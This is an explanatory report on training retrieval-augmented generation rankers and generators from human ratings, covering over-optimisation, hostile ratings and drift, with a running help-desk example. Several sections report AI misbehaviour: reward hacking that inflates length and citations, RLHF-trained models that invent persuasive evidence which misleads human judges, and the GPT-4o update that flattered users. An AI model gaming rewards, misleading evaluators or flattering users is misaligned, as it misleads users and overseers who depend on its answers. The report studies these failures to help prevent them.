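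The researchers then collected more conversations with the improved bots and trained SeeKeR again. The F1 of its replies rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar kinds of task and from 20.9 to 21.5 on new ones. They did not have people evaluate this version, so automatic scores are the only evidence that the second round helped.

Meta also used the FITS data to train a much larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3 (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). One model with 175 billion parameters performs every step except the web search itself, with a code in its input specifying the step. In the FITS evaluation, people judged 64.8% of its replies to be good, compared with 43.0% for a general model of the same size that was given a few examples of each step. Corrections to small bots seem to have helped train this far larger one, although only part of the improvement can be attributed to FITS because BlenderBot 3 also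 learned from many other datasets.

Unlike ordinary employees, the crowdworkers were paid to give feedback after every reply. Xu and colleagues warn that asking for so much detail could drive real users away. A help desk could instead ask a few people in the personnel department to correct a sample of bad answers step by step, and collect only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from everyone else.

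### Training one component or both

Recent comparisons mostly use answer keys instead of raters. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training the retriever, the generator or both in four small systems. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches on two question sets, and the training time for the first set.

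| Components trained | HotpotQA | PopQA | Hours on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.3 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Retriever | 11.1 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| Generator | 28.4 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 40.6 | 27.4 |
| Both, jointly | 29.5 | 41.6 | 49.3 |

Joint training here treats the probability of the correct answer as an average over the retrieved documents:

P(*a* given *q*) = Σ P(*d* given *q*) × P(*a* given *q* and *d*)

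The first factor comes from the retriever and the second from the generator. Raising the total makes the retriever favor documents from which the generator is likely to write the correct answer. (The version in the table applies this formula one word at a time.) Joint training did about as well as training the two separately, but took almost twice as long. It needs no relevance labels, but it does need the text of a correct answer. A help desk could perhaps use answers that its experts had approved, but a thumbs-down doesn't include a correct answer.

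Training the generator accounts for most of the improvement, though probably not all of that gain comes from better use of evidence. Exact match counts a correct answer inside a longer sentence as wrong, so the generator could score higher simply by learning to be brief. The retriever's contribution depended on how much training improved its searches. On HotpotQA, the share of needed documents among the top five rose only from 19.1% to 21.4%, and the answers hardly changed. On PopQA, it rose from 17.4% to 30.8%, which added 5.6 points with the original generator and 8.5 with the trained one. This suggests that better retrieval helps more when the generator can use it.

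CoRAG, the system in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, gives its ranker and generator the same reward, which is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. During training the generator reads only one document per question, so it is clear which document to credit. The ranker learns to place documents that led to correct answers above those that did not, and the generator learns through reinforcement learning.

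To separate the two contributions, the CoRAG researchers put the original version of each component back after training. These are the percentages of answers that contained the reference:

| Ranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.8 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 49.7 |
| Trained | Original | 66.3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Original | Trained | 70.1 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
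| Trained | Trained | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 58.3 |

The trained ranker made almost no difference with the original generator, but added between 0.2 and 2.7 points with the trained one. The trained generator was also less sensitive to document order. On Natural Questions, shuffling the documents lowered its score by only 0.4 points. Ranking mistakes therefore affect readers less, but there is also less to gain from improving the ranker later.

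*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a similar pattern. It trains a question rewriter, a document selector and a generator, all on the F1 of the final answer. On HotpotQA, the full system scored 48.3. The score fell to 47.9 without the document selector and to 47.1 without the question rewriter. A better query can bring in documents that were missing, which a selector can't do because it only removes documents already found.

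*Rethinking the Reranker* uses the ranker only to train the generator and leaves it out of the finished system. It rewards the ranker most for choosing documents from which the generator answers correctly about half the time, so that the generator practises on difficult but solvable questions. Average exact match over three question sets was 44.2 with both stages of training, 42.2 without the ranker's stage and 36.8 without the generator's. On HotpotQA, however, the score was higher without the ranker's stage (41.9 against 38.8). A ranker trained this way would serve readers poorly, because they need documents that lead to a correct answer every time.

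Training the retriever and the answer generator together does not guarantee that both improve. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) describes an earlier joint method that found better documents than a simpler method on two question sets but produced worse answers.

### Deciding which component to train

Generator training may not be the best starting point for every company. Many of the experiments that showed its larger gains used small generators that had never learned to answer from documents, and stronger models fail differently. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) separated questions whose documents contained enough information from those whose documents did not. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered well when the information was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead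 of declining when it wasn't. Smaller models often failed even with sufficient information. If a company has a strong generator, most of its remaining errors may therefore come from retrieval.

To find out, the help desk can take a sample of badly rated answers and check what the generator received. If document A was not among the candidates, the retriever or the search query needs work. If A was a candidate but the ranker left it out or placed it below B, the ranker should be trained. If the generator received A and still answered "ten days", the company can run the question again with A alone. If the answer is then correct, B caused the error, and either a ranker that drops B or a generator that takes the dates into account could fix it. If the answer is still wrong, the generator is probably at fault.

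Better retrieval scores don't always mean better answers. *EncouRAGe* (2025) reports tests in which a ranker chose ten documents from a pool of 10 to 100. In nearly all of them, the answers stopped improving once the pool reached 30, though retrieval scores kept rising. At that point, further work on the ranker is unlikely to satisfy more readers.

If the generator is misusing good evidence, the quickest remedy to try is drafting several answers, provided that some of them are right. If they are all wrong, the generator needs retraining, and rewarding only the final answer may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning that used the search results properly, as judged by another language model. The share of reasoning steps that passed this test rose from 60.8% to 69.7% on average, and exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The gain in reasoning is less certain because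 the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result. In a check of 100 examples, the judge agreed with a human reader 91% of the time.

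## How training toward ratings can lower quality

Training a ranker on predicted ratings can lead to over-optimisation, where the predicted rating keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Human ratings can also directly train a ranker to select the wrong documents, because readers sometimes approve wrong answers and can't rate documents the ranker hasn't selected.

### Higher scores, fewer correct answers

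Suppose the help desk trains a reward model on its readers' votes, and the model's scores turn out to follow this rule:

score = 2 × (share of answers that are correct) + 0.3 × (length in hundreds of words) + 0.1 × (number of citations)

Training could plausibly reward length and citations, since Search Arena's voters favored both, even when the citations were irrelevant. In training, the ranker tries four selections of documents for questions about leave. The figures are hypothetical.

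| Documents selected | Words | Citations | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 50 | 1 | 80% | 1.85 |
| Current rule and its guidance notes | 150 | 3 | 90% | 2.55 |
| The same, plus last year's rule and notes | 300 | 6 | 70% | 2.90 |
| The same, plus the rules of four earlier years | 450 | 10 | 50% | 3.35 |

The first change improves the answers, because the notes help the generator apply the rule. After that, each old document gives the generator another source to cite and another outdated figure to repeat. Accuracy falls from 90% to 50% while the score keeps rising. The last selection leads the second by 0.80 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which means the reward model predicts that 69% of readers would prefer the last selection's answers.

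In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a generator on a similar reward. No people rated the answers. Instead, a program counted citations, legal terms and words, without checking whether the answer was correct. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the average answer grew from 107 to 193 words and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Most of the fall occurred because longer replies hit the length limit before the last line, where the model had to state its answer. The share of replies with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Of the 35 or so usable answers after training, 66% were right, compared with 56% of usable answers before training.

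A company would probably notice missing answers, but bad citations are harder to spot. Every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers passed an automatic format check, so they concluded that a company has to look citations up in a database. The equivalent for the help desk is to check that each cited rule is still in force and contains the figure in the answer.

### Measured curves

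The same rise and fall occurs with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained several models against a reward model for summaries, allowing some to move further from the original model than others. People compared the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

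Measuring such a curve in detail takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used simulated ratings. A large reward model played the part of the human raters, and its scores counted as true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against the smaller ones. They measured how far the system had moved from its starting point as

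*d* = √KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] over the new system's answers. When the system picked the best of *n* drafts, true quality followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 drafts. Picking the best of four gives *d* = 0.8, so a company that chooses among a handful of drafts would be well short of the peak in this example.

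Quality peaked higher when the reward model was larger or was trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A help desk that collects six ratings a month would need about 28 years to collect that many, although newer reward models may need fewer comparisons.

Quality falls when the reward model's errors favor something that training can produce more of, such as length. Other kinds of error do less harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Random errors do limited harm. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors and the true quality both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an answer that scores two points above average is really one point better on average. The average gain in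 quality is half the gain in score, but it never becomes a loss.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference training, the method behind DynamicRAG, shows a similar decline. None of these experiments trained a ranker. A ranker probably has fewer ways to exploit a reward model, because it can only choose among existing documents.

### Limiting how far the ranker moves

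The usual protection is to limit how much training can change the system, as RRPO does with clipping and a penalty. It isn't clear that a penalty helps more than stopping training earlier would. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality depended only on how far the system had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by contrast, says that a larger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

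Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied where to set the limit. According to their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the limit on KL. Loosening the limit helps until *K* reaches about log *M*, and after that it risks over-optimisation. In experiments with simulated ratings, peak quality closely followed the predicted dependence on *M* from 600 comparisons to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, that 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%. A company with few ratings should therefore keep its new ranker close to the old one, and collecting more ratings will justify only slightly larger changes.

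Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings to forecast the gain before any training. From a sample of items that several people had rated, they estimated *A* and *B* in

gain ≈ *A*√KL + *B* × KL

which has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' curve for choosing among drafts. A negative *B* means that the gain will start to level off. The forecasts were more accurate on new items than forecasts from *A* alone or from how consistently people rated. However, the researchers checked them only up to a KL of 0.10, and picking the better of two drafts already gives 0.19. The method can help a company decide whether a reward model is worth using at all, but it can't show where quality will peak.

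Collecting new ratings also helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained very small models over four rounds, collecting simulated ratings of the latest model's answers in each round. Heavy training made quality collapse in the first round but no longer did so by the fourth. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The most reliable approach was to keep all earlier ratings and restart each round from the original model, because models that had badly over-optimised often failed to recover. A help desk should therefore keep a copy of its ranker from before any training on ratings.

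### When people approve wrong answers

Even a reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would reward mistakes that readers can't detect. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. That assumption is doubtful when an employee asks how much leave carries over, because someone who could judge the answer would seldom need to ask.

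In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward was automatic and depended on passing two simple tests, much like the tests people tend to write.

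Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
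|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more correct. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. People made more mistakes when judging the answers, although they spent at least as much time on each one.

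In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the experiment. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

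The original figures therefore probably overstate what ordinary training would do. But the critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judgements, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. A help desk could also easily create similar faults. A ranker can leave out the document that the generator needs, and a reward model given only the question and the answer can't detect whether the documents support the answer.

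The company should therefore give the reward model the selected documents too, and test each new ranker on questions that the personnel department has already answered. Findings by Wen and colleagues provide some support for rewarding correctness separately. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

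OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed by themselves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

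Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. But the user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good user results, and later called that the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about a day.

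OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers more weight and consider an early trial with volunteers. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials went well. A help desk could similarly have the personnel department read a sample of a new ranker's answers and give it the power to stop the release. The GPT-4o case is only one example, but the experts noticed something that the ratings had missed.

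### Documents that never get rated

Only documents that the ranker selects can earn ratings, so its early mistakes can become permanent. Suppose document A has an approval rate of 80% over many ratings, and the company publishes a clearer page, D, that would satisfy 90% of readers. If the ranker always selects the document with the highest approval rate, it will never select D, which has no ratings. If it tries D once, there is a 10% chance that the reader rejects the answer, leaving D with an approval rate of 0%, and the ranker will never select it again.

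If a poor document gets good early ratings by luck, the ranker keeps selecting it, and later ratings bring its average down. A good document with bad early ratings is selected less often, so most of the mistakes that last are of this kind. A ranker that reads the text can do better, because it may give a document a high score for resembling one that readers rated well, but this doesn't help a document unlike any that readers have rated. Rarely needed pages also get few ratings. If people rated answers as seldom as Google's developers did, a page that answers ten questions a year would get one rating about every 17 years.

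*Iterative Expectation for Multi Period Information Retrieval* (2013) describes this loop in a test on logged clicks. The method found some relevant documents that were missing from the original search results. Since nobody could have clicked on them, the method lowered their scores and stopped selecting them. The researchers then limited it to documents that the old ranking had shown, so it could do no better than the old ranking.

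Weighting can't help documents that the ranker never selects, so the system has to try some of them deliberately. In *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011), a search engine set aside a controlled share of its traffic for random exploration. The method in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) gives priority to the documents with the fewest observations and varies their positions at random. *Exploration of Unranked Items in Safe Online Learning to Re-Rank* (2023) warns that a simple random strategy tests items outside the original ranking inefficiently.

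These methods were designed for clicks, which are far more plentiful than ratings. If a help desk with six ratings a month used 5% of its answers for trials, it would get a rating for one trial about every three months. It would do better to have the generator answer old questions from the untested documents and ask the personnel department to grade the results. Every trial would then get a grade, and no employee would receive a bad answer because of a trial. The trials should include documents that the retriever missed, because, as *Query Chains* points out, a method that only reorders existing results can't learn to connect new documents with a question.

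### Careless and hostile ratings

Random mistakes make ratings less informative but don't usually reverse them. If 75% of readers prefer the five-day answer and 40% of voters click at random, the five-day answer still gets 65% of the votes. Aouad and colleagues simulated raters who sometimes chose the worse answer. These mistakes changed 33.6% of the labels, but peak quality still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way. However, the simulated raters made most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality, while someone who clicks at random also gets easy comparisons wrong.

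Hostile ratings are more dangerous because they all favor the same answer. Suppose 100 honest readers prefer the five-day answer by 75 to 25, and people who want the old leave rule back add 60 votes for the ten-day answer. The ten-day answer then wins by 85 to 75. The simulation did not cover such attacks. Limiting each employee to one vote would stop a few people from casting all 60, but it would not stop 60 people from acting together. The company also needs the personnel department to grade a sample of the same answers, which would show that the ten-day answer is wrong however many people vote for it.

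Discarding the votes of people who often disagree with others is risky, because careful raters disagree too. The paid raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time.

### Small groups of users

An average can hide harm to a small group even when every rating is honest. Suppose 95% of employees have the standard contract, and the other 5% have older contracts that allow ten days. A new ranker that always puts document A first raises approval from 70% to 78% in the large group and lowers it from 70% to 30% in the small one. Overall approval still rises from 70% to 75.6%. FeedbackQA reports a similar result with real ratings. Average accuracy improved, but accuracy on the WHO questions fell.

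Reporting results by group would reveal the problem, but there are too few ordinary ratings to do this. Of the six ratings a month, only about one every three months would come from employees with older contracts. The company would have to ask some of these employees to grade a set of answers before each release. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* similarly recommends hiring raters from affected groups when people may disagree about what a good answer is, though it did not test this.

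The two groups need different answers to the same question, so better ratings would not be enough if the ranker can't distinguish the groups. The system must also give the ranker each employee's contract type.

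## Why a trained ranker and its ratings go out of date

A ranker trained on honest, careful ratings can still get worse over time. Training fits it to the documents, questions, raters and generator of one period, and all four keep changing. Researchers call this drift. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* describes the resulting loss of retrieval quality as silent, because the system keeps answering without an error message.

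### Four kinds of change at the help desk

Suppose the company raises the carry-over from five days to seven in January and publishes the new rule as document E. The retriever searches an index, which is a stored copy of the collection, so E can't reach the ranker until someone refreshes the index. The refresh also removes document A, the old rule, if the company has withdrawn it. But many employees approved "five days" when it was correct, and even after a refresh, training on their ratings would still favor an answer that is now wrong. E and A also share nearly all their wording, so the ranker will probably score them alike, and any old rating that separates five days from another figure favors A.

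A ranker can also go out of date when employees start asking new questions, such as whether they can work from abroad for a month. The index may already hold the right document, but nobody has rated an answer about working abroad, so the ranker has to rely on what it learned from questions about leave. The company needs ratings of answers to the new questions, or grades from the personnel department.

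Raters' standards can change while the documents and the correct answers stay the same. After a dispute over pay, for example, employees might want every answer to include the date of the rule, and start rejecting an answer of just "five days", which they used to approve. The reward model would keep predicting their old preferences, and only new ratings could correct it.

Finally, the company might replace its generator with one that compares dates and ignores document B on its own. The old labels that marked B down for misleading the previous generator would then matter less, and a long contract that the previous generator misread might become useful. The company would have to run old questions through the new generator and have people judge the answers.

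| What changes | What goes out of date | What refreshing the index does | What else the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The index, and ratings of answers that followed old rules | Adds new documents and removes withdrawn ones | Delete or correct the affected ratings |
| Questions | The range of subjects that the ratings cover | Helps only if the answers are in new documents | Collect ratings or expert grades on the new questions |
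| Raters' standards | Older ratings, and the reward model | Nothing | Collect new ratings |
| Generator | Document labels, and the reward model | Nothing | Generate and judge new answers to old questions |

### How LongEval tests systems over time

LongEval is a yearly evaluation of how the first two kinds of change affect search systems. Each research team builds a system once, and the organisers test it on later snapshots of the same collection. LongEval scores lists of documents rather than written answers, and its relevance labels come from clicks rather than ratings, so it can't measure the effect of a new generator or of changed standards for answers.

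The 2025 web task in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) used monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant. Teams received 19 million documents and about 119,000 questions from June 2022 to February 2023. The test snapshots ran from March to August 2023 and contained another 14 million documents and about 63,000 questions. The further apart two months were, the less their documents overlapped.

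Miyaguchi, Afrulbasha and Pramov (2025), in *DS@GT at LongEval*, explain how the organisers turned clicks into labels. They assumed that people read down the page, so a click shows that the person also saw the results above it. A document's score for a question is

clicks on the document / times it appeared at or above a clicked result

If a page appeared at or above the clicked result 40 times and people clicked it 10 times, it scores 0.25. The organisers then converted these scores into three levels of relevance.

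The topics, such as water, cars and taxes, were chosen once, at the start, because they were expected to stay popular. Stable topics make the months easier to compare, but they probably understate how much people's questions change, and a help desk can't limit its employees to stable topics.

### How far scores fell on the web

LongEval's main score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. A relevant document in first place counts fully, and one in third place counts half. The table shows four systems from the 2025 web task. The last two columns compare each system's score with that of BM25, the word-matching method, in the same month.

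| System | March | May | August | Fall, March to August | Lead over BM25 in March | Lead in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 33% | 94% | 45% |
| Boosting pages from past clicks | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 29% | 88% | 47% |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 22% | 73% | 50% |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 10% | – | – |

RACOON combined query expansion by a language model with evidence from earlier months. The second system only moved up pages that earlier users had clicked for the same question. RISE worked out titles for the documents and matched questions against web addresses. Of the three systems, RISE ranked third in March and first in August.

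BM25 isn't trained on clicks or ratings, so its 10% fall can't come from outdated training. August's questions may have been harder, or its labels sparser. The shrinking leads are better evidence of drift, because each month's questions were the same for all the systems. The two systems that used past clicks lost about half their lead, as one would expect if some of the pages they had learned to favor had changed or disappeared.

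Past clicks were still useful in August, when both systems beat BM25 by more than 40%. Old ratings may similarly lose much of their value to a help desk but remain useful. LongEval doesn't test this directly because, as Cancellieri and colleagues report, no team trained or fine-tuned a retrieval model on the earlier snapshots.

The systems with the highest scores were not the ones whose scores fell least. A BM25 variant that treated time-dependent questions differently lost only 6% between March and August, but it scored 0.216 in March and 0.203 in August. RACOON lost a third of its score and still finished far ahead. In their plan for the 2025 round, Cancellieri and colleagues describe the same pattern in the two previous years. In 2024, ranking the systems by score gave much the same order six and eight months after the training data, but ranking them by how much they had declined did not.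 A company that chose the ranker with the smallest decline could easily end up with a poor one.

### Where scores held or rose

Almost half the web systems improved between March and May 2023. Average scores rose in the 2023 round and fell in the 2024 round. The starting date a company picks can therefore determine whether it sees any decline.

LongEval's 2025 science task had only two snapshots of CORE, a large collection of open-access papers. The first covered mid-November to mid-December 2024 and was tested with 99 questions. The second covered January 2025 and was tested with 492 new ones. Nearly all the systems that Cancellieri and colleagues compared scored higher on the second. The best system in January, a version of BM25 that searched the full text of papers, rose from 0.102 to 0.292. Nobody had retrained it, so the rise must come from differences in the questions, documents or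 labels. The ranking of the systems was also much less stable than in the web task, with a correlation of 0.50 between the two snapshots, compared with 0.89 between March and August on the web.

The 2026 science task covered a longer period, with snapshots for March to May, June to August and September to November 2025. In *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, Wu and Yang (2026) give the official scores, again based on clicks, for their own systems and two baselines.

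| System | March–May | June–August | September–November | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 48% |
| Qwen3 retriever | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 45% |
| BM25 on full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 45% |
| BM25 on full text, with publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 37% |

This time the best of the systems was also the steadiest, and its lead over ordinary BM25 grew from 6% to 29%. It adjusted the order of the candidates partly by their recency,

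recency = exp(−age / *h*)

where *h* controls how fast the value of a new document fades. If *h* were one year, a paper published today would score 1 and a two-year-old paper 0.14. The system gave recency more weight for questions about current developments than for questions about established work. A help desk could use the same idea to rank the seven-day rule above the five-day rule before anyone had rated an answer from it.

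However, the weights need careful testing. In Wu and Yang's development tests, a badly calibrated version of the date adjustment cut the score of full-text BM25 from 0.330 to 0.009, because it moved barely relevant papers to the top. Adding citation counts to the date adjustment made no difference to the official scores.

Refreshing an index can also add competing papers without adding better answers. For the 100 training questions, every relevant paper with a known date appeared before March 2025, so papers added that spring mostly served as distractors. Some of them may have been useful but had too little time to collect clicks. Wu and Yang propose a weekly rule for deciding when to refresh the index, but they did not test whether it improves results.

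### Documentation that moved without losing its answers

Technical documentation is closer to a help desk's collection than the web is. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) compared October 2024 and October 2025 snapshots of ten collections of code and documentation about building applications with language models. The number of text chunks from LangChain, the main project, fell by 67%. They also took 203 questions about LangChain from the programming site Stack Overflow and split the accepted facts in their answers into 640 items. A language model judged which documents supported each item, and it found support in the 2025 snapshot for all but one.

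LangChain's share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%, while related projects such as LlamaIndex supplied more. This shift would have worsened the results of a ranker that had learned to favor one source, but scoring each text by its content could have turned up the same facts elsewhere.

Twelve of the 14 retrievers tested scored lower on their top ten results in 2025, though most drops were modest. BM25 fell from 0.228 to 0.187, and a Qwen3 retriever with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.503 to 0.480. The order of the retrievers barely changed on one measure (a rank correlation of 0.98) but changed more on another (0.69), which checks whether the results cover every needed fact.

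These results are encouraging for a company that reorganises its documents, but much less informative for one that changes its rules. The test measured whether the 2025 documents still supported facts from the older answers, not whether those facts were still correct. If the help desk kept document A in an archive, the test would count "five days" as fully supported even after the rule had changed to seven.

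### When raters' standards change

The Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores, normally gives each answer one fixed score. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the score depend on the time *t* when people choose:

P(*i* beats *j* at time *t*) = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−(*r*ᵢ(*t*) − *r*ⱼ(*t*))) ]

What a company wants is the scores at the present time, *T*. Estimating separate scores for every past month would take far too many ratings, so the researchers estimate only the present ones and give older choices less influence. In training, each choice's contribution to the loss gets the weight

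γ^(*T* − *t* − 1)

where γ is between 0 and 1. Choices from the most recent period get a weight of 1, those from the period before get γ, and those from the one before that get γ². With γ at 1, this is ordinary training. The researchers call the method NS-DPO, for non-stationary direct preference optimisation. They used it to train a generator, but the same weights would work in the pairwise loss for a reward model or a ranker.

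Suppose ten employees a month compare a short answer about leave with a longer one that gives the date of the rule. For eight months, eight in ten choose the short answer. Then standards change, and for two months only two in ten do. If all votes count equally, the short answer still wins with 68%. If each month's votes count half as much as the next month's, the short answer's share drops to 35%. That is still above the current figure of 20%, but it correctly ranks the longer answer first.

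Discounting leaves the company with less rating data to learn from. If a help desk collected six ratings a month and used a monthly γ of 0.95, its ratings would never together carry more weight than 120 new ones, however long it kept collecting them. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 ratings. In Son and colleagues' theory, γ should be smaller when preferences change more, but a company seldom knows in advance how much they will change.

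All the drift in the experiments was artificial. In one, the researchers spread 10,000 choices over 100 time steps. One reward model made the earlier choices, another made the later ones, and the trained generator had to match the later model. When the two reward models disagreed on most choices and the switch came late, NS-DPO was more accurate than ordinary training by as much as 20%. When they disagreed on 70% of the choices or fewer, ordinary training did about as well, so it can tolerate a good deal of contradictory data.

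A second experiment used answers to opinion surveys and gradually shifted the preferences from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for ordinary training. Giving the model the time of each choice, without discounting any choices, didn't help much. NS-DPO also matched ordinary training when preferences didn't drift, so a mild discount may do little harm where ratings are plentiful.

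### How steady real raters are

These experiments show how to respond to changing standards, but not how quickly real standards change. The 2020 summarization study offers some evidence that standards can stay steady. It repeated the same control comparisons during the project, and the results varied no more than would be expected by chance.

The researchers supervised those raters closely. They trained them, discussed difficult cases with them in a shared chat room, gave every rater some of the same questions to check agreement, and dismissed the weakest raters. Employees who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of an answer get no such training or supervision, and different people may leave ratings from one year to the next. The study also covered summaries, and what counts as a good summary may change more slowly than what employees expect from a help desk.

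*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that it was difficult to keep label quality high over a long period when labels were collected continuously during training. The researchers often did not discover a drop in quality until a training run had finished, and by then the reward model had already learned from some of the bad labels. Quality fell because the labelers took less care, not because their preferences changed, but a log of ratings looks the same in either case.

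A small change is also hard to distinguish from chance. If 75 of 100 employees prefer the five-day answer one year and 68 of 100 prefer it the next, the seven-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so the help desk couldn't conclude that preferences had changed.

### Why a reward model misjudges a new generator

A reward model trained on one generator's answers may learn shortcuts that work only for those answers. Suppose the old generator wrote long answers only when it had found the full rule. The reward model could then predict ratings well by treating length as a sign of completeness. If a new generator writes long answers to everything, the same reward model will overrate the padded ones.

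More ratings of the old answers wouldn't solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, so it will make some errors. Training makes those errors least common on answers like the training examples. Once the generator changes, the reward model that best fits the old answers is generally not the one that best fits the new answers, even with unlimited data.

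Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the ratings it already has, giving more weight to answers that the current generator is likely to write. For an answer *a* that a rater chose over *b*, the weight is

[ π(*a*) × π(*b*) ] / [ π₀(*a*) × π₀(*b*) ]

where π is the probability that the current generator writes an answer and π₀ is the probability for the generator that wrote the rated answers. If the current generator is twice as likely to write each of the two answers, the pair counts four times as much. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much.

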